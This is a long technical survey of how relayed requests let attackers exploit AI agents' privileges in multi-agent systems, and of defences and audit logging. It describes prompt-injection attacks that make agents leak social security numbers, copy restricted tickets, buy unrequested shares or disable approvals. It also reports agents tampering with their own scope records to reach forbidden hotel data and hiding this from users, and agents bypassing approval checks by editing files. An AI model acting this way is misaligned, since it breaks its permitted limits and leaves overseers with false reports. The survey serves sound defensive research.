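Checking the user's permissions does not protect data from an attacker when the user is entitled to see it. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested this with a simulated personnel database that had a public table and a private one holding employees' social security numbers. An orchestrator directed one agent that queried the database and another that sent emails. The database agent could open the private table only while a person with the right permission was using the system, so an attacker using the system directly could not get the numbers.

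The attacker instead left an instruction in the public table. It had no effect until an employee with access to the private table asked an ordinary question and the database agent read the instruction. In a successful attack, the database agent used that employee's access to read the private table, and the orchestrator passed the numbers to the email agent, which sent them to the attacker.

Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times. They counted an attack as successful only if the right numbers arrived at the right address, and reported the results as:

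queries per leak = all runs ÷ runs with a leak, rounded up

The table gives the results when the attacker did not know how the database was organised.

| Model | 5 rows per table | 20 rows per table | 100 rows per table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 34 | 56 |
| o4-mini | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks |

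These models date from 2025, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. The size of the database made no consistent difference.

Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious, but how well it resisted depended on the attacker's goal. In a version without the email agent, the attacker tried to get the private numbers copied into the public table. Claude leaked them about once in 78 queries on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that training against phishing may have protected it in the email version, but they did not test this.

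In the version without email, when users dealt with the database agent directly, GPT-4.1 leaked once in 167 to 250 queries and Claude never leaked. With an orchestrator between the user and the database agent, GPT-4.1 leaked once in 42 to 63 queries and Claude began to leak, while Gemini leaked slightly less often. Testing a model's safety on its own is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with other agents.

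The choice of model for each role also mattered. When Claude was the orchestrator and the other agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the system still leaked once in 6 to 16 queries. The weaker database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, so Claude never saw the wording that might have made it suspicious. When GPT-4.1 mini was the orchestrator and Claude ran the other agents, most cases produced no leak, and the rest took at least 84 queries. In a relay, the agent that first reads the outside text may be the only one with a good chance of recognising an attack.

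The attackers in these tests used no log, but Naik and colleagues compared attackers who knew the structure of the database with attackers who did not, which gives some idea of how much inside knowledge helps. They consider the difference small, and for Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini it mostly was. GPT-4.1, however, leaked roughly two to three times as often when the attacker knew the structure. An intruder could learn such details from several sources, including a log that stores the arguments of database queries.

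Naik and colleagues calculate that a leak rate of even one in 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days. The estimate seems to assume that everyone makes one query a day, each as risky as the queries in the tests. In a large database, many queries would not involve the planted text, so a real leak would probably take longer.

### A reviewer that approves everything

Some companies will have a second agent review a request before a privileged agent carries it out. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reviewer fails. In their system, a researcher agent gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the task, and an executor changes a database of emails. A simple program passes the task from one agent to the next. They used one model, Gemma 4 31B, and ran 60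 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

They kept two results apart:

- judgment bypass rate = the share of attacked unsafe tasks on which the validator's review failed or never took place
- unsafe action rate = the share of unsafe tasks that the executor carried out

The first attack replaced the validator with a program that approved everything. With no other check, the executor carried out every unsafe task. Adding an authorisation check in front of the executor reduced this to none, even though the validator still approved all of them.

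The researchers built the takeover of the validator into the test, so the 100% does not measure how easily an attacker could achieve one. The 0% shows that the check enforced its policy, but the first version of that policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results. They got 0% again with a handwritten list of permitted actions, but the same team had written both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

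The check required a signed token tied to the task and looked up whether a policy allowed the action. In a smaller test with 60 runs per condition, the attacker had the signing key. The token alone stopped no unsafe actions, while the policy lookup alone stopped all of them. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key approved a request, but not that the request was allowed. Tokens may still help against attackers without the key, but the researchers did not test this.

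In the second attack, the validator was a working model, and the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The executor carried out no unsafe tasks, with or without the authorisation check. But the forgery caused the validator to block about half of the legitimate tasks as well.

Safin and colleagues then added an agent that removed forged approvals before the validator saw them. The share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49% to 7%. The validator became slightly less strict and approved 3 of 72 attacked unsafe tasks, but the authorisation check stopped all three.

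The forged approvals were blatant, and the researchers expect subtler ones to succeed sometimes. The result contrasts with the tests by He and colleagues, in which agents nearly always obeyed text that reached them as a user's message. In Safin and colleagues' system, the forgery arrived inside a summary of retrieved material. That may explain part of the difference, although the models and attacks also differed.

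### ServiceNow agents that recruit each other

Demonstrations on software that companies buy show that an attack can work there, but they give no success rates. In one of the clearest, the security firm AppOmni found that an agent in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform, could get a more powerful agent to carry out a stranger's instruction.

This relied on an intended ServiceNow feature. Agents that a company publishes to the same chat channel join one team by default, and each can find the others. If an agent cannot complete a task alone, the platform's orchestrator looks for another agent on the team that can.

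Aaron Costello, who led the research, set up a user who could create support tickets but not read other people's. He placed an instruction in one of this user's tickets. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, that agent called on a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user the administrator role or emailed out the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout.

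The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted public database of agent products, lists this demonstration as risk research, not as an incident. It involved a relay, but Costello did not need a log to find the agent that could edit records because the orchestrator chose it for him.

Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the interaction. Here that person was an administrator, so the agents could open the restricted ticket.

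According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security team confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated the product's documentation. Costello likewise said, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. Customers therefore have to prevent this behaviour themselves. AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of tools that edit records or send email, and that companies put agents with different jobs in separate teams.

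AppOmni sells software that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But if ServiceNow did confirm that the behaviour was intended, the attack almost certainly worked as described. It is unclear how many customers both kept the default settings and let powerful tools run without approval.

### A partner agent that gives orders

A powerful agent may also be the one asking for help. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built two demonstrations of this in late 2025. A financial assistant could see a user's portfolio and buy shares. It used the A2A protocol to get market news from a research assistant, which the attacker controlled.

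Before delivering the news, the research assistant sent the financial assistant extra messages within the same session. In the first demonstration, these were harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its conversation with the user and a description of its tools. In the second, the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the news summary at the end.

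The financial assistant was a confused deputy, but the attack reached it in what should have been a reply, not in a request relayed up a chain. Felt and colleagues had left the same gap in their Android defence, which reduced an app's permissions when it received a request but not when it received an answer. The gap is difficult to close for agents too, because an agent that cannot act on what it learns from others has little reason to ask them.

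This case is the most direct evidence on how an attacker might learn an agent's privileges. The second demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools, either from public information or from the first demonstration, so an attacker could find out by asking the agent. Logs mattered only afterwards, when the financial assistant's activity log showed the extra messages and the purchase.

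Unit 42 had not seen the attack used outside its own tests. It attributes the problem to misplaced trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A, and says that any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation could be affected. The risk is lower where one administrator controls all the agents. This is true of the shop's four agents, but it would no longer be true if the shop hired an outside agent to track parcels.

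According to Unit 42, the most effective fix is to pause before a sensitive action and ask the user to confirm it through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. Unit 42 also recommends signed agent cards, which would let the financial assistant verify who runs the research assistant but would not stop a properly identified partner from turning malicious. Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI agents, so Unit 42 has the same kind of commercial interest as AppOmni.

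### Coding agents that change each other's settings

Besides using a second agent's existing permissions, an attacker can give it more. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) summarises work on this by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Many programmers run several coding agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, on one computer. Each agent's settings determine, among other things, when it must ask the user for approval.

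Rehberger had earlier shown that a prompt injection could make Copilot edit its own settings and turn off user approvals. According to Willison, well-designed agents now restrict changes to their own settings. Rehberger's later attack got around this restriction by having one agent change another agent's settings. The second agent could then do things that had previously required the user's consent, including changing the first agent's settings.

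The change reaches the agent through a file, so neither agent has to accept a request from the other, and a rule about which requests an agent may accept would not help.

Rehberger presented the attack as possible with the tools and default settings of September 2025, and Willison mentions no victims in his summary. A tool audit log would probably add little for the attacker, who mainly needs to know which coding agents a programmer has installed. The weakness is that both agents can write to the same files. Willison responded that he should get into the habit of running such agents in a locked-down container, which limits what a program can reach on the computer. This would protect one agent's settings from another only if the two did not share a container.

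## Keeping authority tied to the original requester

A relayed request gains privileges when the last agent in the chain uses its own permissions rather than the original requester's. The main defences limit that agent to either what the requester is entitled to or what they asked for. The first limit alone would still allow a payment that the requester is entitled to but never requested, and the second alone would allow one that they requested without being entitled to it.

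### The intersection rule

The simplest rule is that a chain may do only what the requester and every agent in it may do. If P(x) is the set of permissions that x holds, then:

permissions of the chain = P(requester) ∩ P(agent 1) ∩ … ∩ P(agent n)

Felt and colleagues tried a version of this on Android, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes it for companies' agents. Careless delegation instead gives the chain the union of its members' privileges, so whoever starts it can get anything done that any member can do.

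Suppose the example shop has a manager who may use all three tools, while customers may only search the help articles.

| Chain | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, help agent, orchestrator, finance agent | Nothing | Search help articles, issue refunds |
| Manager, finance agent | Issue refunds | All three tools |
| Manager, orchestrator, finance agent | Nothing | All three tools |

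In the last row, the rule blocks a legitimate task. The manager asks the orchestrator to refund a lost parcel. Both the manager and the finance agent may issue refunds, but the orchestrator may not, so the intersection is empty. The shop gave the orchestrator no tools as a precaution, so under this rule the orchestrator cannot coordinate anything.

The shop could give the orchestrator all three tools, but then an intruder who took it over could use them directly. It would be safer to record what an agent may pass on separately from what it may do itself. Felt and colleagues noted that where a permission has a monetary limit, the intersection should take the lowest one:

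maximum refund = min(requester's limit, orchestrator's limit for passing on, finance agent's limit)

A manager with a £500 limit can get a refund of up to £200 if the request goes through an orchestrator that may pass on requests for up to £200 and a finance agent that may pay up to £300. A customer with an undelivered £38 order can get £38. If a persuasive complaint led the orchestrator to request £380 for that customer, the payment check would still refuse it. This works only if the customer's limit comes from the order record and not from the complaint, which the customer wrote.

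*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes the two arrangements that this rule is meant to avoid. If every agent inherits the requester's full authority, an agent that only summarises complaints for the manager could also issue refunds. If every agent uses only its own account, some tasks become impossible. Tallam concludes that the requester's permission should be necessary for an action but not sufficient.

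The limit also has to hold when ordinary faults occur. Tallam examined a company product that was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When the product failed to link a session to its workspace, it silently gave the user broader access, even though no attacker was involved. The engineers changed it so that a request now fails if its session can't be linked to a workspace.

### Tokens that name the requester

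The payment system can apply the manager's limit only if it knows that the request came from the manager. Many companies already use OAuth, a family of standards that let a program act for somebody with limited access. One of them, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another as work moves along. The manager's refund could proceed as follows:

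1. The manager logs in and receives a token that names the manager.
2. The orchestrator sends this token and its own to a token service, and asks for a new one to use with the finance agent.
3. The service issues a token that names the manager as the person the work is for and the orchestrator as the party acting.
4. The finance agent makes a similar exchange before it calls the payment system. The new token still names the manager, with the finance agent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier one.

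This preserves the requester's identity, which was lost in the invoice attack, but does not by itself reduce anyone's permissions. Under the standard, earlier actors are informational only, and a service should base its decision on the person and the current actor. Dantuluri and Sundi rate the standard as only partly able to narrow permissions at each step. The token service could apply the intersection rule when it issues a token, but only if someone configures it to.

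The method also needs an initial login. Anyone can use the shop's chat window, so the shop would have to ask customers to sign in before they could request refunds. An ordinary OAuth permission covers a type of action rather than a particular task, but a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token describe a single transaction, including details such as its amount and recipient. Surapani and colleagues point out that services still need a shared vocabulary for these details, and that no standard translates a request in ordinary language into them.

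The Model Context Protocol adds a rule against passing tokens through. Each token must name the server it is for, and a server that needs another service must obtain a separate token instead of forwarding the one it received. Without this rule, a careless or malicious tool server could use an agent's token elsewhere, and the next service would treat the call as coming directly from the agent. But if the server uses its own account for the next call, the requester's identity is lost again. The rule only limits where a token works, so the server still needs something like token exchange to preserve the record of who made the original request.

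MCP's July 2026 revision also lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when an operation needs them. Surapani and colleagues consider this useful but note that the protocol's authorisation rules cover only the step between an agent and a server, not a chain of agents. Many servers do less than the specification requires. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. The surveyors tested 119 servers with OAuth, and all had at least one authentication flaw.

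### Capabilities that shrink at each hand-off

Macaroons, a capability token format from 2014, let any holder add a restriction that nobody can remove, such as an expiry time or a limit to a single order number. An orchestrator can therefore give another agent a weaker token than its own, though the restriction only helps if the service that receives the token can check it.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) applies the idea to chains of agents. The delegating agent signs a child token that grants no more authority than its own token. Before each action, a checker works back from the last token to the first without relying on earlier checks. At each step, it verifies the signature and confirms that the child token stays within its parent's limits and that neither has been revoked. Separate rules limit which types of agent may delegate to which and how long a chain may become.

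*DelegateGuard* combines such capabilities with labels for data. A person's request becomes a grant that lists:

- the agent that holds it
- the purpose
- the kinds of data the agent may move
- the permitted operations
- the permitted destinations
- how many further hand-offs the agent may make.

A monitor outside the model compares every proposed action with the grant and refuses it if any item fails to match. When an agent delegates, the new grant must satisfy these conditions:

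- data(child) ⊆ data(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- remaining hand-offs(child) < remaining hand-offs(parent)

The child's purpose must also fall within the parent's.

For example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator passes the formatting to a worker. The worker's grant lets it transform the text and send it only to the user. An attacker has planted an instruction in the contract to send part of the text to an outside address. If the worker tries to follow it, the monitor blocks the message because that address is not in the grant. The monitor does not have to recognise the instruction as an attack, and the worker can still deliver the summary.

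This arrangement would also allow the manager's refund. The shop could issue a grant for one refund on one order, and the orchestrator could pass it to the finance agent. The orchestrator would need no permanent access to the payment system, because it would receive its authority with the task.

#### What the tests found

DelegateGuard's developers tested it on five kinds of office work, including contract summaries and code review. They used two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 attacked cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. The monitor blocked all of these actions. The design nearly guarantees this result, because every attack involved an action outside the grant. The developers describe a similar test as a check that the software matched its specification.

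A longer test, where agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal, is more informative. Without protection, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With DelegateGuard, 9 leaked data, and the agents completed all 45 harmless runs. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's legitimate task was to post a comment that outsiders could read, and it put the secret in that comment.

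The developers prove that any monitor that ignores what a message contains has this weakness. If the monitor allows a harmless message to a public destination, it must also allow one containing a secret with the same sender, purpose, label and destination, because it cannot tell them apart. In another test, a filter that looked for the secret text stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

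In the test against attacks designed to stay within an agent's permissions, data leaked as rarely with a fixed list of permitted destinations as with DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard's capabilities helped in ten other cases, blocking actions that the list allowed. In five of them, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

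The protection depends on how accurate the first grant is. When the developers added one unnecessary outside address to it "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Each check took one or two millionths of a second, so the hard part is writing accurate grants and making sure that agents can act only through the monitor.

#### Cancelling a grant

A requester may cancel a task halfway through. Reid and colleagues warn of orphaned agents, which keep running after an operator stops the agent that supervised them. DelegateGuard cancels every grant derived from a cancelled grant, so an orphaned agent could keep running but could no longer send anything.

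Short-lived tokens are a weaker solution for fast agents. According to an analysis that Tallam cites, the number of unauthorised calls after a cancellation can grow as:

calls after cancellation ≈ calls per second × seconds left on the token

An agent that makes five calls a second with a five-minute token could make about 1,500 calls before the token expires. If it had to renew its permission after every ten calls, it could make no more than ten between renewals, however fast it ran.

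### SEAgent's labels and flow graph

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a defence that checks where a request came from. It uses mandatory access control, which means separate software enforces the rules and the agents cannot waive them.

The operator first labels every tool, agent and document database. A tool's labels show, for example, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and whether an outsider could have written its output. An agent is labeled either "trusted" or "unfiltered", which applies to anything nobody has verified.

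As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of who sent information to whom. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One policy forbids any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool with sensitivity above low, no matter how many agents lie between them.

In the smart-lock attack, the graph ran from the third-party search agent to the smart-lock agent and then to the unlocking tool. SEAgent blocked the call because the search agent was unfiltered and the tool was highly sensitive, even though the smart-lock agent still trusted the message.

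#### The zero and what it depends on

Ji and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo is a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks against an unprotected agent succeeded 39.14% of the time on AgentDojo and between 7% and 80% of the time on InjecAgent, depending on the kind of attack.

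Both benchmarks test single agents. For confused deputies, Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark and used the smart-lock attack as a case study, so the zero says little about relayed requests in general. It also rests on several assumptions:

- The labels are correct. A language model proposed them and people corrected them.
- The tools come from a trusted supplier.
- An agent oversteps its task only when an attacker prompts it to.
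- The policies cover the attack. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call.

In a test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms when tasks used one or two tools, and its false alarm rate was 5.13% when they used three or more. Both false alarms blocked an agent that had read Wikipedia, which the labels treated as unfiltered, from saving a health record or booking an appointment. The rate would probably be higher in work that depends on outside text, such as paying invoices that arrive by email, because the test policy would block a sensitive payment that followed from an unfiltered message.

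The policy checks took a few thousandths of a second. SEAgent's memory system had a larger effect on performance. It clears each agent's context after every round and retrieves only what seems relevant, so that old text cannot influence later actions unnoticed. With this system on, the share of correct tool calls in one benchmark fell from 72.97% to 68.29% overall, and from 74.39% to 50% in tasks with two tools. Single-tool tasks took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83. In longer tasks with several agents, the memory system cut the text the models processed by about a third without reducing success, but that test did not include labels or policies.

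SEAgent would not solve the shop's original problem. Its policies can refer to agents, tools and databases, but not to users. If a customer asks the help agent for a refund, the request passes through three trusted agents, and none of the test policies would stop it.

### What current frameworks lack

Most of these methods are not part of the software developers commonly use. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in confinement in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. They also compared nine existing standards against eight requirements for safe delegation. The table shows their ratings for three standards that complement each other. SPIFFE gives each running program a verifiable identity.

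| Requirement | Token exchange | SPIFFE | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace authority to a person | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Narrow it at each hand-off | Partly | No | Yes |
| Make a stolen token useless elsewhere | No | Yes | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Yes | No |
| Cancel authority throughout the chain | No | Partly | Partly |
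| Keep a complete audit record | Partly | No | No |
| Decide outside the model | No | No | Yes |

None of the nine standards meets all eight requirements, and none fully meets the ones on cancellation and audit. The ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications. Their two tables disagree about whether MCP provides any support for key replacement, cancellation and audit, so individual ratings deserve some caution.

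The broader finding has independent support. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's agent toolkit. It found that none of them checks each call's inputs against a permission by default. Surapani and colleagues found a similar gap in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. The software checks every call, but an agent that helps another uses its own role's permissions rather than a reduced set of the permissions the user delegated.

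In Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation, a broker of about 160 lines narrowed credentials. It also issues short-lived tokens, ties each one to the receiving agent's identity and checks every tool call. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. An attacker who had a stolen token and could impersonate the agent was able to use the token, as the researchers expected. They have not connected the broker to the frameworks they criticise or tested it with a live model.

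### Valid credentials for an unwanted action

A chain of valid credentials does not show that anyone wanted the action. In the earlier example, an agent summarising complaints for the manager reads an instruction to pay a complaint's author. If the orchestrator is allowed to pass on refund requests, the intersection rule permits the payment, and the token correctly names the manager.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) traces this to the fact that whoever holds a token may use all its permissions, whether or not that use continues the request that led to the token. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a system cannot have a confused deputy if it ties every effect to the request behind it and to the authority that came with that request. The proof covers permissions that the requester has but deliberately withheld. For agents, the hard part is establishing this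 tie, because a model reads the manager's request and the stranger's complaint as one stream of text.

A user's restrictions can be lost between agents even without an attacker. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, describes how the goal survives each hand-off while the restrictions weaken and then disappear. For example, an agent told to "prepare the refunds but don't send them" might pass on only "prepare the refunds."

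A narrow grant would solve the manager's case, because permission to summarise complaints does not include permission to pay. The objection still applies whenever the grant is broader than the task, and people often describe tasks too loosely for anyone to write an exact grant.

#### Tracking where information came from

One defence is to check which text led to an action. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The system labels the invitation as untrusted. When the assistant tries to look up the salary, the system blocks the lookup because the task covers only the calendar and the request came from untrusted text. It blocks the email for similar reasons.

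A check in software next to the orchestrator can trace text from the invitation to the email, but an agent might bypass it by calling the email service another way. A check in the email service covers every call but has no access to the invitation. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

A stricter method, CaMeL, fixes the sequence of actions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, agents using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it. Ji and colleagues found a way around it. In the attack, a homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, so the agent followed the planned steps in order but gave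 the wrong person access.

#### Checking calls against a plan

Another approach is to work out in advance what the request should require. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a language model write a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools. The model saw no emails, web pages or tool results, so planted text could not influence the plan. Ordinary software then compared each tool call with the plan, which took about six microseconds.

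Shavit applied the method to recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the results for 76 tasks as the checks became stricter.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
| Tools in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and inputs | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, inputs and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection. Later checks stopped a few more attacks but flagged many more harmless tasks, often because the agent worked in a sensible order that the plan did not include.

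Shavit then let agents read the user's own mail, files and records without a check, reasoning that reading does no harm until the agent changes or sends something. When the system checked tools and inputs but not order, 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step. The system flagged 25.4% of harmless tasks and blocked 8.8% outright. A second model reviewed flagged calls and cleared 7 of 28 harmless ones and none of 226 harmful ones. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

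These figures may overstate the protection, because a recorded agent cannot look for another route after a refusal. They may also understate how many tasks an agent could still finish. A much simpler defence, in which a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, reduced successful attacks to 6.5% in live runs without lowering performance. In Shavit's live test with the newer GPT-5.2, the model followed none of the 20 planted instructions even without protection, so the test could not show whether the audit helped. Nobody has tested the audit against attackers who know how it works.

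A plan also doesn't identify who made the request. Shavit simulated sessions in which another person took over an account partway through. The intruder's requests produced new plans and the tool calls matched those plans, so the audit detected the takeovers no better than chance.

### Three requests at the shop

Comparing how each defence handles the same requests makes the difference between entitlement and intention clearer. In the table, the customer has signed in, the orchestrator may pass on requests, and the shop has labelled complaints as unfiltered and refunds as highly sensitive.

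| Request | Intersection rule | Grant for one task | SEAgent's test policies | Plan-based audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer openly asks for another customer's address. | Blocks | Blocks | Allow | Allows |
| A complaint asks for a payment while an agent summarises complaints for the manager. | Allows | Blocks | Block | Blocks |
| A customer falsely reports a lost parcel, and the shop has no delivery record. | Allows | Allows | Allow | Allows |

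In the first case, the customer asks for something they have no right to, so checking that the action matches the request won't stop it. In the second, the manager has the right to the action but never asked for it. A grant for one task handles both cases if it is written narrowly enough, because it combines the requester's rights with the purpose of the request.

No permission system can detect the lie in the third case. The shop would need a person to review the claim or better evidence, such as the courier's tracking data.

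### Asking a person

Human approval can supply judgement that a rule lacks, but only if the person can see what they are approving. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "allow this action?" prompt can turn the approver into another confused deputy, who authorises an action without knowing whose request it serves. They want the prompt to show the action, its inputs and destination, the limits of the task, and the sources that influenced the request. For example, adding "requested in a customer's complaint" to "pay £380" gives a manager a reason to refuse.

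They would reserve approval for serious actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. People who receive too many prompts start approving them mechanically, or grant permanent exceptions to stop them. SEAgent offers such an exception when it asks a user about a blocked path, and accepting it weakens the defence for every later request that follows that path.

An agent can also bypass an approval rule by using a tool that the rule doesn't cover. If the rule covers only the "send email" tool, for example, the agent may be able to send the same text by sharing a document. Tallam cites a study of the automatic permission check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something bypassed the check because the agent made them by editing files. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends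 attaching the approval requirement to the underlying ability, such as sending data outside the company, so that it applies however the agent does this.

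## Logs that allow investigation without exposing privileges

Some relayed requests will get past the defences and need investigating. If the example shop refunds £380 on a £38 order, an investigator needs to know which customer's message started the task, which agents handled it and where the amount changed. An intruder who reads a log of these details learns which agent pays refunds and how a request reaches it. Surapani and colleagues call a complete log a high-value target because it may hold the full task, the agents' reasoning, personal data and the permissions listed in each token.

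### What a log needs to reconstruct a relayed request

The shop's present log has one entry for the file lookup and one for the refund, and neither mentions the customer. A log that could trace the refund to its source would look more like this:

| Entry | Parent | Agent | Action | Requester | Scope at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Help agent | Passes complaint to orchestrator | Customer 871 | Pass on requests about order 5518 | Allow |
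| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator | Asks records agent for the order | Customer 871 | Request a lookup of order 5518 | Allow |
| 3 | 2 | Records agent | Reads customer file | Customer 871 | Read order 5518 | Allow |
| 4 | 1 | Orchestrator | Asks finance agent for a refund | Customer 871 | Request up to £38 on order 5518 | Allow |
| 5 | 4 | Finance agent | Refunds £38 | Customer 871 | Refund up to £38 on order 5518 | Allow |

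Each entry records its own number and the number of the entry that caused it. An investigator can trace the refund in entry 5 back to entry 4 and then to entry 1, where the customer's complaint came in. PROV-DM, a standard vocabulary for recording the history of data, has a relation for this called "acted on behalf of". Surapani and colleagues point out that following this relation repeatedly gives the whole delegation chain.

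The scope column matters because an investigator who looks up the finance agent's role a month later may find that its limits have changed. If the scope in entry 5 had been "up to £500", the shop would know that someone had written the grant too broadly and that the payment check had worked as designed. Surapani and colleagues also want the log to include the original task and what each tool returned, since returned text may have prompted the next step.

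Separate logs for each agent can contain most of this and still leave an investigator unable to trace a request. The finance agent's log would list the orchestrator as the source of the request, and the customer would appear only in the help agent's log. The investigator would have to match entries by time and order number, which gets harder when many refunds are under way or the agents' clocks are out of sync. Agents at different companies may also log in different formats, an agent in the middle may have left the task's limits out of its summary, and one deleted log can remove the only record linking the others. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for this problem, in which a call has a valid credential and passes every check, but nobody can connect it to a task a person authorised.

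Full records are expensive to store and search, because one task can involve dozens of calls and thousands of documents. One compromise is to keep the complete history only for high-risk actions and summarize the rest. At the shop, the log would then be most detailed about refunds, which an intruder would also most want to read about.

### Entries that point to the wrong party

Parent numbers are only useful if each entry identifies the agent that acted. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Stochastic Deputy* that entries can fail to do this. They tested hotel-booking agents in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user could access several hotels, but each task concerned only one.

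The server logged each call under the session named in the call's credential. Some agents used a credential from a neighbouring session, so the server logged their calls under that session instead. One Claude agent that had kept within its limits appeared to have obeyed a malicious instruction, because the server had logged another agent's leak under its session. The researchers used timestamps to identify the sessions whose credentials other agents had used, since each trial made all its own calls within a few minutes.

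The researchers believe that most production audit logs have this weakness, though they examined only their own system. In the trials, the credential was an unprotected file. The company's real server uses signed tokens, and it rejected all seven kinds of invalid request they tried. But a signature only shows that nobody altered the token. If another agent presents it unchanged, the log will still record the owner's name, unless the token works only with a key that the owner holds.

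The same trials show the value of recording the scope in force at each call. In one version of the test, the booking tool gave agents no way to ask for another hotel. In 12 of 56 trials with an ordinary-sounding request for another hotel's figures, agents got the data anyway by tampering with the record of their own scope. An early detector that looked for unfamiliar credentials caught 5 of the 12, while a check of the scope in force at each call caught all 12. None of the agents mentioned the tampering in its answer to the user, so a log built from agents' own reports would have missed it.

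Even when every name in the log is right, some errors don't show up. The hotel company's log lists the database tables that a query read but not the filter it applied, so if a user is allowed to see data for two hotels and the agent queries the wrong one, the entry looks normal. A safer tool can also leave less evidence. If an MCP tool has no field for the hotel, an agent that follows the protocol can't ask for a forbidden one, so there is no refused attempt for an investigator to find.

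### Rebuilding the flow across agents

*Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, by Wei, Shen and colleagues, presents MAScope, software that combines agents' messages with the operating system's record of files, programs and network connections and looks for attacks in the result. It checks whether the combined sequence fits the user's request, whether sensitive data leaves the system and whether each agent keeps to its role.

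In MAScope's worked example, one agent downloads a document, another uses it to update a script, and a third runs the script, which sends private keys to an outside address. Each agent's step looks like normal work. MAScope raises an alarm because it connects the download to the transmission. This is a single example, with no detection rates.

In *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a later version, now called AScope, on ten attack scenarios they built themselves. People first marked the agents, files and other items involved in each attack, and the paths between them.

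| | Marked by people | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 72 | 55 | 17 | 2 | 85.3% |
| Complete paths | 23 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 66.7% |

The score comes from this formula:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

Most of the gain came from joining the records. When the researchers gave the same model the raw logs without the connections between events, the score for items fell to 21.9%. However, investigators want the complete path, and AScope recovered only a little over half of those. It recovered the whole path in the only one of the ten scenarios that involved abuse of identity or privilege, but one case is weak evidence about relayed requests in general.

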